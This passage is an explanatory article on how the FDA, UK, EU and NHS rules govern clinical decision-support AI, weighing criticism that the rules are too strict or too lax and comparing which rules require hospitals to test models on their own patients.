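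The press release mentions no requirement for models to explain their reasoning. This is consistent with workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority and human oversight a critical condition, much as participants in Ipsos MORI's workshops did a decade earlier. The proposals are not yet law, and a cross-government response will follow, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) page.

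### Too strict or too lax?

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it added conditions that are not in the Cures Act and so held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar complaint in April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The critics had a point about risk scores, which the Act's conditions do not mention. The conditions do not mention urgency either, but the FDA's reasoning about urgency is sound, because a nurse with two minutes to act has little time to review a recommendation.

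FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the agency made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. Oddly, under the relaxed reading, a company with a non-urgent risk score can avoid review by describing its tests, even if the results were mediocre, while an X-ray network must go through the FDA however accurate it is.

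Other critics think the rules demand too little testing. Weak evidence from recalls gives this view some support. In January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The FDA's decision-support guidance, reissued three weeks later, still lists the withdrawn document among existing policies, so developers may not know which of its recommendations still apply.

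These critics could ask for external validation before sale, which Epic's first sepsis model would probably have failed. Companies can reply that such tests take time and money, and that patients cannot benefit from a useful tool until it is released. They can also correctly point out that a model that works at a second hospital may still fail at a third, but this is a better reason to test at each hospital than to skip testing.

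Britain's staged authorisation would be a compromise, because patients could benefit while evidence accumulates. It would depend on hospitals noticing when a model performs badly. In the same press release, Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that worked with the commission, doubts that this can be assumed. She says the real test is whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

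### Who has to test a model locally?

None of the main rules requires a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients before using it. Some come closer than others:

| Rule | Nearest thing to a local test |
|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | The company tests the device, normally at other sites |
| US model cards (until 28 December 2026) | A field for results on local data, which developers can mark as unavailable |
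| US rule against discrimination in health care | Hospitals make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination |
| EU AI Act (from 2 August 2028 for medical devices) | Developers choose data suited to the intended setting, and hospitals monitor the system in use |
| English NHS safety standard for health software | The hospital assesses the hazards of its own installation |

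The American anti-discrimination rule has a gap. A search for tools that use race would have missed the biased algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not one of its inputs.

The English standard requires the hospital to examine its own installation, but staff can list everything that might go wrong with a model without measuring how often it is wrong. The Greater Manchester trusts went further by running chest X-ray software in shadow mode.

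Nonalgorithmic suggests that, from 28 December, American hospitals should write the 31 disclosure items into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and record the alerts that staff override. A large teaching hospital can probably insist on the disclosures and has analysts to check them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to run the test, although its patients may be the least like those in the training data.
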